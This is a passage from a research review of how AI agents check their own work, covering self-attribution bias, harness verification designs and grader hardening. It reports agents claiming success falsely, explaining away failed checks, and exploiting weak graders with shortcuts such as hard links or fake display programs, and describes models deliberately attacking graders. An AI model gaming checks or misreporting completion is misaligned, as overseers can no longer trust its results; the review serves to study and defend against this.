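Self-attribution bias is a model's tendency to judge the same work more favourably when the conversation presents it as the model's own. The table shows how well the ratings separated GPT-5's working patches from its failing ones, measured by AUROC.

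| Arrangement | GPT-5 rates its own patches | Claude Sonnet 4 rates GPT-5's patches |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | 0.99 | not reported |
| Previous turn | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Same turn | 0.89 | 0.99 |

Ratings rose more for failing patches than for working ones, so GPT-5 rated a failing patch above a working one about 1% of the time in a fresh context, 8% in the previous-turn arrangement and 11% in the same turn. If all ratings had risen equally, a developer could have corrected for this by raising the score needed for approval.

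The inflation varied widely by model. Moving from the fresh context to the previous-turn arrangement left the average rating unchanged for some pairs of rater and author, and raised it by as much as 2.2 points for others. The increases occurred mostly when a model rated its own patches.

Models don't seem to rate their work more leniently just because they wrote it. *Self attribution bias when AI monitors go easy on themselves*, a post about the study, reports little sign that models favour their own patches in a fresh context. Placing another model's patch in the rater's earlier reply usually had little effect either. The bias appeared mainly when the rater had written the patch and the patch was also in its earlier reply.

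One reader of the post asked how much of the bias comes from the process that led to the patch, and how much from already having the patch in the conversation. The previous-turn result suggests that the bias can occur without that process, because the researchers inserted only the finished patch. An agent finishing a real task also has a long history of plans and results in its conversation, and the study didn't test whether that makes the bias stronger.

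Some of the numbers need caution. The paper gives a same-turn figure for Claude Sonnet 4 but elsewhere says it presents no same-turn results for work by other models. The 0.99 in a fresh context is also surprisingly high, given that Cuadron and Gupta's reviewers did little better than chance on code whose author they didn't know. The patches may explain the difference, since GPT-5 wrote each patch in one pass, while the agent that wrote Cuadron and Gupta's faulty code had already missed its faults. Another commenter noticed that nearly all the other models seemed to rate GPT-5's patches below those of the much smaller GPT-5-nano, and wondered whether the ratings were very informative.

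### Being told who wrote it

Khullar and colleagues also tried naming the author in the prompt, in a fresh context. The model's average rating typically moved by less than half a point out of ten, whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or no author. They tested this on ratings of the security risk of insecure patches, not on ratings of correctness.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that such labels do bias model judges. To remove writing style, which can reveal an author, they had ten models choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 one-sentence descriptions instead of writing any text. The same ten models then scored the selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence.

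Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. But good selectors got high scores from nearly every judge, and once the researchers adjusted for this and for each judge's strictness, the advantage was 0.003 points. This excludes two judges that gave almost everything the same scores. Including them raised the advantage to 0.181, although the preference was not significant in a statistical model that let the effect vary by judge.

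The researchers then paired selections that a judge had scored almost equally and showed them with a label, sometimes a false one. Selections labelled "your own selection" averaged 4.92 or 4.91, depending on who had really made them. Those labelled as another language model's averaged 4.50 or 4.48. The label changed the score by about 0.4 points, and the true author made almost no difference. The "your own selection" label raised scores above those the judges had given without labels, while the other label lowered them.

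The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because a shift of 0.4 points on a scale from 1 to 7 is about 7% of the range, and half a point on a scale from 0 to 10 is 5%. Story planning also has no right answer, and a label may have less influence when the judge can see that a requirement is unmet.

### Models that accept their own wrong answers

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, found leniency when models judged answers in a fresh context without being told which model wrote them. Six small open models answered questions about medical images, such as whether a scan shows a certain finding or which side it is on. Each model then judged all 20,394 wrong answers from the six, making 122,364 judgements in total.

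A model might accept its own errors because it accepts nearly everything, or because its errors are unusually plausible. The statistical analysis therefore adjusts for how permissive each judge is in general and how readily judges accept each model's errors. It then compares the odds that a model accepts its own errors with the odds that it accepts other models' errors. The six odds ratios ranged from 2.32 to 8.53, all clearly above 1. With an odds ratio of 2.32, a judge that would accept another model's wrong answer to a question 60% of the time would accept its own 78% of the time.

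To test whether this was just a general bias in the models toward their own answers, the researchers drew a smaller sample with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. They measured how much more often each model accepted its own answers than other models', separately for right and wrong answers. The last three columns are in percentage points.

| Model | Odds ratio for own errors | Extra acceptance, own wrong answers | Extra acceptance, own right answers | Difference |
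|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 | 36.0 | 10.0 | 26.0 |
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 | 18.7 | 4.8 | 13.9 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 | 18.1 | 8.1 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 | 14.0 | 13.1 | 0.8 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 | 13.0 | 14.0 | −1.0 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 | 5.8 | 12.9 | −7.1 |

On average, the models favoured their own answers by 17.6 points when those answers were wrong and by 10.5 when they were right, a difference of 7.1 points (95% interval 2.2 to 12.0). A general preference for their own answers could therefore explain more than half of their leniency towards their own errors, but not all of it. The extra leniency towards errors comes from three of the six models. MedGemma had the highest odds ratio but favoured its right answers as much as its wrong ones.

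Models may be lenient towards their own work without favouring it. A model that checks an answer by working it out again will tend to agree with itself, whether it was right or wrong the first time. When the models answered 1,503 questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers, about 76% of the new answers repeated the old error or were compatible with it, and only 8% were correct. This looks more like the same gap in ability affecting both the answer and the check than favouritism, although Jin and colleagues don't claim to have identified the cause. A recognisable answer style could also contribute.

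The task was to answer a question about an image, and the judges could check the answer only against the image they had already misread. Their average accuracy, with right and wrong answers weighted equally, was about 55%. An agent, by contrast, changes something and can then inspect the result.

Asking a more specific question helped even when the same model did the checking. In Jin and colleagues' method, MirageCheck, the model answers the original question again without seeing its first answer. If the two answers conflict, the model writes a neutral question about whatever in the image would decide between them. A fresh call answers that question from the image without seeing either earlier answer, and another call decides which of the two the observation supports. MirageCheck cut the average share of wrong answers accepted from above 70% to 39.5%. Part of that drop came from rejecting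 more answers, both right and wrong, but balanced accuracy also rose, to 61.2%.

### A test that found no self-preference

Guey and Bougault tested whether models resist corrections to their own writing. Their prompts came from IFEval, a set of tasks with instructions that a program can check, such as writing in capital letters. For each draft that broke an instruction, they found one small edit that fixed the error without breaking another instruction. The official checker confirmed both the error and the fix.

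The author then decided whether to accept the edit. It did so in the conversation where it had written the draft, so authorship and shared context were both real. A different model made the same decision in a new conversation. Neither knew that a program had approved the edit. The self-preference gap is

G = r_author − r_fresh

where r is the share of good edits rejected. A model that defends its own draft would have a positive gap.

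| Author | Drafts | Author rejects (%) | Fresh model rejects (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 34 | 13.7 | 8.8 | +4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 19 | 17.5 | 15.8 | +1.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 19 | 15.8 | 29.8 | −14.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13 | 15.4 | 43.6 | −28.2 |
| All | 85 | 15.3 | 20.4 | −5.1 |

The 95% interval for the overall gap runs from −12.9 to +2.7 points. Taken at face value, this allows only a slight self-preference. When authors rejected a good edit, they nearly always gave a fault in the edit as the reason. In 39 rejections, only one author said it preferred the original.

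All four authors rejected about 15% of edits, but the fresh models rejected anywhere from 9% to 44%, so the gap depends mostly on which models served as comparators. Comparators that reject many edits could hide a real tendency among authors to defend their own work. This is less of a problem in an earlier pilot, which used only two models, each as the comparator for the other. Authors and fresh models both accepted 84.0% of the edits in that pilot, but with 27 drafts the interval was 13.6 points either way. In a still smaller pilot, the researchers changed only whether they told a model that a draft was its own. Acceptance was 44.3% when they said it was and 43.5% when they said it wasn't.

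A verifiable criterion may well reduce leniency. If the request was to include a name, the model can look for the name, and its earlier belief that the draft was fine has little influence. It is harder to see whether a patch works, so that belief can have more influence. But this can't be the whole explanation, because *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) also used IFEval and found that judges favoured their own output. In its wider tests, comparing models of similar ability weakened the preference but never removed it, and on IFEval more reasoning effort didn't reduce it.

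The kind of decision may matter more. Judges in the rubric study had to decide whether a response met a requirement, which is close to what an agent does before it claims completion. In Guey and Bougault's experiment, the models that wrote the drafts were given a fix and didn't have to find the fault. The experiment also included no harmful edits, so a model that accepted every suggestion would have appeared unbiased. It is good evidence that these mid-tier models don't resist changes to their own drafts, but weaker evidence that they would notice unfinished work.

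### What would help

Leaving "you wrote this" out of a review prompt is easy, and Chae and colleagues' results suggest that it removes a small upward bias in scores. Telling the judge that another model did the work would lower scores, but nobody in these studies tested whether that makes verdicts more accurate or only harsher. Hiding the author can't help when the judge has the same gaps as the model that did the work. Jin and colleagues' judges were never told whose answers they were reading, and they still accepted their own errors more often.

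The obvious remedy for self-attribution bias is to clear the context, which Khullar and colleagues describe as relatively easy. Developers may still prefer to ask a follow-up question in the same conversation because this is simpler and can reuse earlier computation.

A test with planted errors found a much smaller benefit from a fresh context. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) used 30 documents, scripts and pieces of code, most likely generated by Claude Opus 4.6, with five planted errors in each. The same model reviewed them either in the original session or in a fresh one. F1, which falls with both missed errors and false alarms, was 27.1% in the original session and 28.6% in the fresh one, a difference that could be due to chance. Song's earlier report on the same data, *Cross-Context Review* (2026), had claimed a clear advantage for fresh sessions, but that advantage disappeared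 after Song excluded a run whose records might not have been genuine model output.

This doesn't contradict the patch experiment, because the planted errors weren't mistakes the model had made. The fresh reviewer also didn't see the original request, which could have reduced the benefit of a fresh context. A reviewer checking a completion claim in a fresh context should see the request, since otherwise it can't recognise a weaker substitute for what was asked.

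The most direct remedy for shared gaps is to use a second model whose gaps are different. In Song's experiment, one review by the original model and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the original model. But the pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being better at reviewing this material rather than from its being a different model. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than the original model.

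### Comparisons still missing

None of these studies separates all four causes on the same piece of work. Guey and Bougault never asked the model that wrote the draft to judge it in a new conversation, so their comparison changes authorship, context and model at once. Jin and colleagues never had a model judge its own answer within the original conversation. Song used planted errors, so that study doesn't cover mistakes the model made itself.

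An experiment on completion claims could start with finished agent runs that an independent check has graded. The agent would judge its result at the end of its own run. The same model and another of similar ability would also judge it in fresh contexts, with the same request and tools. Each judge would see the work with a true label saying which model produced it, a false label or no label. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) tests whether a program becomes more correct after another model reviews it, and the experiment could usefully measure that as well as the verdicts.

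Researchers would also need to sort the failures by how close they came to meeting the request, because Khullar and colleagues' pass-or-fail grades can't show whether models are more lenient towards near misses.

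## Seventeen ways to organise checking, compared

Researchers tested the remedies described so far, such as a fresh context, a second reviewer or a message from outside, on different agents and tasks, so their effect sizes can't be compared directly. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built 17 ways of checking into one harness and ran them all on the same tasks. The team, from Cornell University and Alibaba, used seven coding models: Qwen3.7-Max, Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro, DeepSeek V4-Flash, Kimi-K2.7-Code and MiniMax-M2.5. Each model attempted 31 tasks from TerminalBench 2.1 and about as many from SWE-bench Verified, three times each. Without added checking, the models solved an average of 55.1% of the terminal tasks and 70.9% of the software issues.

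### Four points at which to step in

The designs differ first in when the harness intervenes.

- Instructions at the start (two designs). The harness tells the agent to run its result the way a user would, read the real output and fix whatever is wrong. It adds that rereading the code without spotting a fault "isn't evidence". One version puts this in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the harness gives the model, and the other adds it to the user's request.
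- Reminders during the work (three designs). After each edit, or every third turn once editing has begun, the agent gets a message telling it to run what it has changed before continuing, and to write "unverified" if it can't. The harness sends at most four per run.
- A gate at completion (eight designs). When the agent stops calling tools, the harness sends one more message and then accepts the agent's next stop. The mildest version asks the agent to reread its changes, and others ask it to run them. The harshest tells the agent that an automated check has found the task incomplete, although no check has taken place. Two designs also fire when 80% of the time limit has passed, to leave time for repairs.
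- Independent review before acceptance (four designs). A second model, the critic, starts in a fresh context with the request and access to the agent's machine. It lists the requirements, tests each one by running the result, and sends any objections to the agent. The agent can revise once, and nobody reviews the revision.

The case for reminders came from runs without any added checking. On terminal tasks in those runs, only 6% to 14% of agents' editing turns were followed by a recognisable check before the next edit. This is compatible with Luo and colleagues' finding that agents nearly always check their first complete solution, because they usually check after many edits rather than after each one.

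### Average gains and costs

The gains below are in percentage points, averaged over the seven models. Each range covers the designs in that row. Costs include the critic and any revisions, and are given as multiples of the cost without added checking.

| Design | Gain, Terminal-Bench | Gain, SWE-bench Verified | Cost, Terminal-Bench | Cost, SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions at the start | 1.2 to 3.3 | −1.1 to 3.9 | 1.03–1.08 | 0.93–0.94 |
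| Reminders during the work | 3.5 to 5.4 | −0.3 to 3.6 | 0.90–1.12 | 0.85–0.89 |
| Gate that asks for another look | 0.7 to 4.8 | −0.5 to 4.1 | 1.13 (one design) | 1.20 (one design) |
| Gate that rejects the work | 2.1 to 6.0 | 4.1 to 6.2 | 1.60–1.76 | 1.48–1.56 |
| Independent review | 5.9 to 9.5 | 3.9 to 6.6 | 1.13–1.25 | 1.00–1.04 |

Completion gates raised scores by an average of 3.6 points across designs on Terminal-Bench and 2.6 on SWE-bench Verified, while independent review raised them by an average of 7.7 and 5.4. Reminders raised scores less than review did but often saved money, because the agents wrote 14% to 25% less output on Terminal-Bench and 7% to 10% less on SWE-bench Verified.

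Small differences between designs mean little, because one more solved run raises most models' scores by about 1.2 points and the tables give no confidence intervals. Effects also varied widely between models. An automated request to run and check the work raised Qwen3.8-Max's score on Terminal-Bench by 12.0 points and lowered DeepSeek V4-Flash's by 10.7. Sending the after-edit reminder as a user message instead of a system message raised its average gain from 3.5 to 5.4 points on Terminal-Bench, but changed a 3.6-point gain to a 0.3-point loss on SWE-bench Verified.

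The researchers also chose the tasks partly by how well models had done on them before. If they used the same runs for selection and as the baseline, models would do better on any second attempt at some tasks they had first failed through bad luck, and every design would look better than it was. Any such inflation can't be large on the software issues, because several designs gained nothing there, and it should affect all 17 designs alike.

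### Rejecting finished work

When the gate prompted agents to inspect their changes, they took a median of four to six more steps, depending on the model. After a flat rejection that appeared to come from the user, they took 12 to 19 more and changed files in 86% to 96% of the runs. More than half of the terminal solutions would have been correct without any intervention, so agents must often have edited work that was already right.

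Such edits are often harmless. In Cuadron and Gupta's simulation of mistaken users, nearly all correct work stayed correct after an unnecessary repair round in the same conversation. But *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents edited source files after more than half of mistaken complaints, wasting turns and sometimes breaking working code. Agents that first recorded which claims they had tested made 38% to 60% fewer unnecessary edits, because they could ask the user for a failing example instead.

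Even a sensible request to test again can spoil a result. In one terminal task, Kimi had to set up a Git server that publishes two branches as web pages with specified text. A gate prompted it to recheck the work as a real user would, so it pushed new text to both live branches and watched the pages update. It left the test text there, and the result failed the official grading. Qwen3.7-Max, which received only the instructions at the start, made a similar mistake on the same task. It deleted the repository to prepare for another test, which also removed the script that published the pages, and it failed to rebuild the set-up.

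Zhang and colleagues let their critics write temporary tests in a separate folder but forbade them to change the agent's result.

### What the critic saw

The four review designs differ in where the critic starts and how much it sees. A task-first critic lists the requirements from the request alone. A claim-guided critic reads the agent's work first and looks for claims to disprove, which include each statement that something is "tested" or "done" and each decision the agent made about an ambiguity. Both kinds of critic see the agent's changes. In two of the designs, the critic also sees the whole run, including the agent's reasoning and messages.

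| What the critic saw | Starting point | Gain, Terminal-Bench | Gain, SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes only | Task | 6.9 | 6.6 |
| Changes only | Agent's claims | 5.9 | 5.1 |
| Whole run | Task | 9.5 | 3.9 |
| Whole run | Agent's claims | 8.4 | 6.1 |

On Terminal-Bench, critics that saw the whole run did better from either starting point. The combination that did best there did worst on the software issues.

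The 5.9 is also not quite comparable with the other terminal figures, because Zhang and colleagues measured that design against a baseline of 56.8% and the other three against 55.1%. That design solved 62.7% of the tasks, slightly more than the 62.0% for the task-first critic that saw only the changes. With a common baseline, the order of those two designs would reverse, so the terminal results give no reason to prefer either starting point when the critic sees only the changes.

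A third test used 18 visual tasks, such as building a playable game or a 3D lamp configurator. Human raters compared results produced with and without checking, and did not know which was which. Net preference, the share of comparisons the checked result won minus the share it lost, was 21.2 points for a critic that saw only the changes and 13.2 for one that saw the whole run. When the critic also had to look at the rendered result, these scores rose to 23.8 and 21.6. The starting instructions, reminders and gate included in this test scored between −3.2 and 2.7.

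Much of that advantage comes from one model, Qwen3.8-Max, whose net preference with a critic was between 71 and 92 points, for reasons that aren't clear. Across the other six models, the averages fall to about 11 points with critics that saw only the changes and 4 with critics that saw the whole run, or 13 and 10 when visual inspection was added. Review still helps these six models on average, though much less, and critics that saw only the changes still do better than those that saw the whole run.

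Zhang and colleagues recommend giving the critic only the request and the changes by default, partly because reading the whole run makes it 29% to 43% more expensive. That is reasonable on cost, but in their terminal results the critic did better when it read the whole run. Advani's judges, by contrast, did better when they couldn't see the agent's closing message. Zhang's critic could run the agent's work and test its claims, which may be why the agent's own account did less harm.

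### One review, from finding to repair

Qwen3.7-Max had to rewrite an old COBOL program in Python so that it produced the same data files. The program moves money between accounts when one user buys a book from another. The agent finished its version and reported success. A task-first critic with access to the whole run then took over.

1. The critic ran the old and new programs on an unusually short input line, which pushed one account's balance below zero.
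2. The account files differed. The Python program had written the balance as -1999998820, and the COBOL program as 1999998820. The COBOL field has room for ten digits and no sign, so the new file was 103 bytes long instead of 102.
3. The critic reported that the minus sign made the balance too long for its field.
4. The agent reproduced the difference before changing anything. It then removed the sign, fixed the width of the field and ran both programs on the critic's input again.
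5. All three data files now matched, and the result passed the official tests.

The request was to reproduce the old program's behaviour, so dropping a minus sign from an account balance was correct here, though it would normally be a serious bug.

In a separate run without review, the same model compared the two programs on one valid and one invalid transaction, then declared success. It failed the official tests because the account file didn't match. This suggests that the review made the difference but doesn't prove it, since nobody graded the reviewed agent's first version.

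Agents don't always fix the faults that checking finds. A critic correctly told GLM-5.2 that its program didn't finish cleaning up when a user cancelled it, but the run hit its 45-minute limit before the agent had fixed the problem.

### More tasks solved, not more accurate verdicts

The results measure whether the agent's final work passed the official tests. They don't show how often the critic was right. Suppose p is the share of solutions that are correct before review, r the share of incorrect solutions that end up correct after it, and s the share of correct solutions that it spoils. Then:

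gain = (1 − p) × r − p × s

The best terminal design had p = 0.551 and a gain of 0.095, so agents still failed 35% of the terminal tasks. If the review broke no correct solutions, it fixed about 21% of the incorrect ones. If it broke 5% of the correct solutions, it must have fixed about 27% of the incorrect ones. The published gain is consistent with either case. A careless critic could also produce a gain if the agent ignored its false alarms.

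The gate that rejects everything is a rough baseline for review, because it acts like a critic that always objects and never explains. On Terminal-Bench, rejection gained 4.0 points on average across its three designs and review gained 7.7, so the critic's findings seem to have helped there. On SWE-bench Verified, the average gains were almost the same, at 5.2 points for rejection and 5.4 for review.

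Much of the gain from review on the software issues came from Kimi, which improved by 13.8 to 20.7 points in every review design. The other six models gained only 1.9 to 4.8 points on average from review, compared with 6.7 from the early rejection gate. The main advantage of review on those tasks was its lower cost. A specific objection presumably saves the agent from searching for a fault, and a favourable verdict ends the run.

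The relative cost of review also depends on the prices of the critic and the coding model. Qwen3.7-Plus, the critic for every model, costs $0.30 per million new input tokens, compared with $1.79 for the two larger Qwen models. DeepSeek V4-Flash costs half as much as the critic, so review is relatively more expensive for that model. Because every model had the same critic, it is also unclear how much the critic's strengths and gaps shaped the results. It comes from the same family as two of the coding models and could have been lenient towards their work, although both gained more than average from review on Terminal-Bench.

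Differences in setup may explain why Zhang and colleagues' critics produced these gains while Cuadron and Gupta's reviewers did little better than chance. Cuadron and Gupta's reviewers had to give a final verdict on code that might have broken an earlier request they had never seen. Zhang and colleagues' critics had the full request for a self-contained task, and the agent that received their objections could test whether they were mistaken before acting on them.

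### More critics or more rounds

On the terminal tasks, Zhang and colleagues also tried repeated reviews by one critic and single reviews by several critics. Both setups used the claim-guided critic that saw only the changes.

| Review | Tasks solved | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| One critic, one round | 62.7% | $0.47 |
| Two critics, one round | 64.4% | $0.60 |
| One critic, up to two rounds | 65.6% | $0.61 |
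| Four critics, one round | 65.8% | $0.62 |
| One critic, up to four rounds | 66.1% | $0.77 |

In later rounds the critic saw its earlier list of requirements but had to test the revised work again. When there were several critics, they worked separately and the agent received all their objections together. This saved money mainly because the agent revised its work once instead of after each round.

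Most of the benefit of repetition came with the second round, which raised Qwen3.7-Max from 59.5% to 70.2% but lowered Kimi from 60.7% to 58.3%.

### Review between Claude and GPT

Zhang and colleagues tested no GPT or Claude model. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* fills a small part of that gap by testing Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on 116 medium and hard programming problems from LiveCodeBench. One model drafted a solution, and either the same model or the other reviewed it before submission.

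| Writer | No review | Review by the writer | Review by the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |

When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's drafts, ten fewer problems passed. Only ten of the drafts had been wrong, so the reviewer had few to fix and many it could break. Useful reviews tended to fix a small flaw, while harmful ones replaced a working draft with a new program that failed. Adding a weaker reviewer to a strong agent could therefore make results worse. However, these problems are much smaller than most agent tasks, and the result could differ when the reviewer can only report a fault, as in Zhang and colleagues' designs.

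### Asking the same agent to be hostile

A simpler approach is to keep one model and give it a much stricter prompt. Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, using Qwen3-Coder-30B on all 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified. After the agent submitted a patch, they prompted it to assume the patch was wrong and act as a hostile reviewer, in up to three passes.

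The prompt addresses several of the errors described earlier. Before looking again at what the patch produces, the agent must work out from the issue alone which result each input should give. It must then trace the fault to its cause and reject changes that only hide the symptom, such as suppressing an error. Next, it must write a temporary script that compares the code's output with those expected results, and try unusual inputs. Finally, it must check that it hasn't broken anything else.

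An agent that runs its code before deciding what the output should be can easily adopt that output as the right answer. Deciding on the expected output first guards, in principle, against a test that merely confirms what the code already does.

With the hostile review, the agent solved 184 issues, compared with 189 in single attempts without it, and used about 4.6 times as many steps. Between 78% and 85% of the review passes changed no code. The agent also kept returning to its first idea, editing an average of 1.1 different places per issue across the original attempt and the reviews, and it could still misread the issue the same way it had before.

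So better wording alone probably doesn't explain why Zhang and colleagues' critics helped. They also prompted the critic to work out the expected answer independently and to avoid checks that a wrong answer could pass. But the critic was a separate model in a fresh context, and the coding agents were mostly stronger than Qwen3-Coder-30B. Nobody has run both arrangements with the same models, so it isn't clear which difference mattered most.

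Mohsin and colleagues didn't test the hostile prompt's instructions individually. They ablated a different method, which searches through up to eight combinations of location and repair and runs the agent's test on the code with and without each patch. This method solved 52.8% of the issues, but only 47.4% when the test wasn't run on the unpatched code. Eight ordinary attempts solved 46.8%, so nearly all of the method's advantage depended on comparing the two runs, which the harness did regardless of the agent's opinion of its patch.

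### Discrepancies that agents explain away

A check can also expose a fault that the agent then dismisses, as happened in three of Kimi K3's 35 false reports of success on terminal tasks. Li and colleagues found that the agent attributed one discrepancy to a defect in its own test program, one to a problem it believed it had already fixed, and one to behaviour that existed before it started. Each explanation was plausible, but the agent's work failed the official tests on all three points.

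Agents usually respond well to a clear error. Li and colleagues examined 192 failure signals in matched runs on difficult terminal tasks. Agents responded to 133 of these by diagnosing the problem or making a targeted repair, which resolved 116. In failed runs, however, agents tended to dismiss or skip the decisive signal when it came from their own test. Wang and colleagues found that agents extending software in stages seldom noticed their own earlier errors, but repaired 34 of the 50 they did notice.

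One reason may be that an agent can doubt its own test more easily than an error from the shell. The test is new code and could well be wrong, and blaming it is a convenient way to explain a failure when the work seems finished. A harness could require the agent to check that explanation, for example by running the same test on the original code. Wang and colleagues' agents rarely checked it.

The harness also affects whether the agent sees a clear error. Kimi K3 wrote a script for an image editor and forgot the command that closes the program. In a harness called PI, the shell had no default time limit, so the command hung until the run ended and the agent never learned what was wrong. In openJiuwen, the shell stopped a similar command after 300 seconds and reported a timeout. The agent then found the missing command, confirmed that the image was correct, and passed the task. This success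 was partly luck, because the editor had saved the image before it hung.

### When the criterion is missing

Only three of those 35 false reports came from an agent dismissing a discrepancy it had found. In the other 32, the agent had not ignored any warning from its checks, so paying closer attention to them would probably not have helped. Li and colleagues trace the problem to the criterion for success, which each agent has to construct without seeing the official tests.

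OpenJiuwen sends the agent a message asking it to recheck every stated requirement before it finishes. The message appeared in 54 of Kimi's 63 runs, but it didn't decide the outcome in any of the matched pairs that Li and colleagues read. The agent designing a game console, for instance, repeated its comparison of mismatched frames. The evidence comes from one run per task and few pairs, so it doesn't show that such a message never helps.

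The project's existing tests don't necessarily provide the missing standard either. In a sample of failures from *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, 184 ended with a passing test and a claim of success. In 93 of these, the last test the agent ran was the project's own suite.

The COBOL repair succeeded because the old program showed what the output should be. The agent had the right standard but had not tried enough inputs. In another of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to speed up a database query without changing its output. DeepSeek V4-Flash cut the time from about four minutes to 0.76 seconds, confirmed that the output was identical and stopped. The official test measured the query at 0.82 seconds and failed it, because the limit was 0.64 seconds, 5% above a reference solution's 0.61. The agent could time its query but had no way to know the limit. In a run without reminders,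 the same model kept trying other versions after its query was already hundreds of times faster than the original, reached 0.47 seconds and passed.

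## Tests that tell the requested change from a substitute

An agent with the wrong criterion for success won't find the right one by repeating its checks. Somebody has to supply a test that the wrong result would fail, and many reasonable-looking tests would pass it. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, found many such tests when they audited the automatic graders of five benchmarks for terminal agents.

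One task was to write a script that clones a disk image, a file that holds the full contents of a disk. The agent's script used "ln -f", which makes a hard link instead of a copy. The script passed the grader, which checked that the clone existed and that its bytes matched the original's.

### Why the hard link passed

On Unix-like systems, a file name points to stored data. Copying a file creates a second set of data with its own name, while a hard link adds a second name for the same data. The grader was therefore comparing the data with itself and could never have found a difference. People usually clone a disk image so that they can change one version and keep the other, but with a hard link, a change made under either name appears under both.

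A better test uses that difference:

1. Create a small throwaway image and run the script on it.
2. Confirm that the clone exists and matches the original byte for byte.
3. Overwrite a few bytes of the original in place.
4. Read the clone again and confirm that it still has the old bytes.

The overwriting has to happen in place. Many programs save a file by writing a new one and giving it the old name. That would leave the hard link pointing to the old data, and the test would wrongly pass.

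| Result of the script | Exists | Bytes match | Unchanged after the original is altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real copy | pass | pass | pass |
| Hard link | pass | pass | fail |
| Symbolic link (a pointer to the original's name) | pass | pass | fail |
| File of zeros, same size | pass | fail | pass |

Identifying the real copy still takes the byte comparison as well as the independence test, because a file of zeros is also independent of the original.

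The general rule is to list the plausible substitutes, find a consequence that only the requested change has, and test for it. Measuring hole length in the mechanical parts worked this way, as did the maintainers' test for the PHP bug.

The audit found other shortcuts of the same kind. The last column applies the rule to each.

| Request | What the agent did | What the grader checked | A test that would fail it |
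|---|---|---|---|
| Make a service wait for a disk at start-up | Added the required setting as a comment | The text appears in the file | Ask the system which disks the service requires |
| Report disk health from diagnostic data | Read the answer from file names such as "failing_hdd" | The reports are right | Swap the names of the healthy and failing samples |
| Make a script work in dash, a basic shell | Made the script restart itself in bash, a fuller one | Output and exit code | Run it on a machine without bash |
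| Set up a virtual display with three resolutions | Replaced the program that lists resolutions with one that prints those three | The printed list | Take a screenshot at each resolution and measure it |

The audit measures which shortcuts the graders would accept, not how often agents substitute weaker work on their own, because these agents were told to look for shortcuts. Without seeing the graders' code, three models found at least one shortcut in 409 of 1,860 tasks, including 47 of the 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.0. A language model decided which passing attempts were shortcuts, and people who checked the first 49 affected tasks found no false alarms.

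### Using agents to find the gaps

Thinking of substitutes is tedious, and a test's author will miss some. Zeng and colleagues gave this job to language models in a loop:

1. The harness moves the grader to its own container and copies over only the files it needs for grading, so the agent can't tamper with the grader directly.
2. A "hacker" model reads the grader's code and gets three attempts to earn full marks without doing the task.
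3. If it succeeds and a judge model confirms the shortcut, a "fixer" model changes the tests, the agent's workspace or the list of files that the grader receives.
4. The harness accepts the repair only if a reviewing model finds that the requirements are intact, every known valid solution still passes, and a fresh agent can still solve the task from the instructions alone.
5. The hacker attacks the repaired version, for up to 15 rounds.

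GPT-5.6 Luna, a relatively weak model, hardened 102 Terminal-Bench tasks in this way. Stronger models then tried both to solve the tasks honestly and to cheat. The table shows the percentage of Claude Opus 5's attempts that succeeded.

| Type of attempt | Original grader | Separate container only | After the full loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 93.1 | 94.4 | 91.2 |
| Attack with no help | 69.9 | 30.1 | 12.1 |
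| Attack using published tricks | 95.4 | 18.3 | 5.2 |
| Attack with the grader's code | 99.3 | 96.1 | 63.1 |

Moving the grader stopped most of the published tricks, which replace the programs that run the tests. It wouldn't catch the hard link, because the grader has to accept the cloning script, so that kind of gap needs a better test.

One hardened task, to write a faster program for averaging a large array on a graphics processor, shows how each repair can lead to another substitute. The hacker's program gave correct results during the accuracy check but saved time by returning zeros when it was timed. The fixer added a check on every timed result. The hacker's next program computed the answer once and returned the stored copy each time, so the fixer supplied new input for every run. The next three attacks failed.

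Repeating the cycle seems worthwhile. When the fixer saw up to 15 attacks but made only one repair, with the same safeguards for valid solutions, Opus 5 still succeeded in 83.3% of attacks that used the grader's code. The full loop reduced this to 63.1%, at a recorded cost of about $1.45 per task instead of $0.24.

The hardened graders are still far from secure against an agent that can read their code. Given that code, Opus 5 beat 71.6% of them at least once in three attempts. The attack rates depend on the judgments of GPT-5.6 Sol, which assessed every successful attack, including its own.

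### Agents that test only what they expect

An agent can also write the test itself, but it must then know which features of a solution the task requires and which are optional. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write checking programs for 222 tasks, then ran each program on a hidden set of valid and invalid solutions, 4,993 in all. The invalid ones included partial solutions, near misses and deliberate attempts to fool the checker.

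The main score adds the percentage of valid solutions accepted to the percentage of invalid ones rejected, then subtracts 100. A checker that always gives the same verdict therefore scores 0, and a perfect one scores 100.

| Model | Valid solutions accepted (%) | Invalid solutions rejected (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
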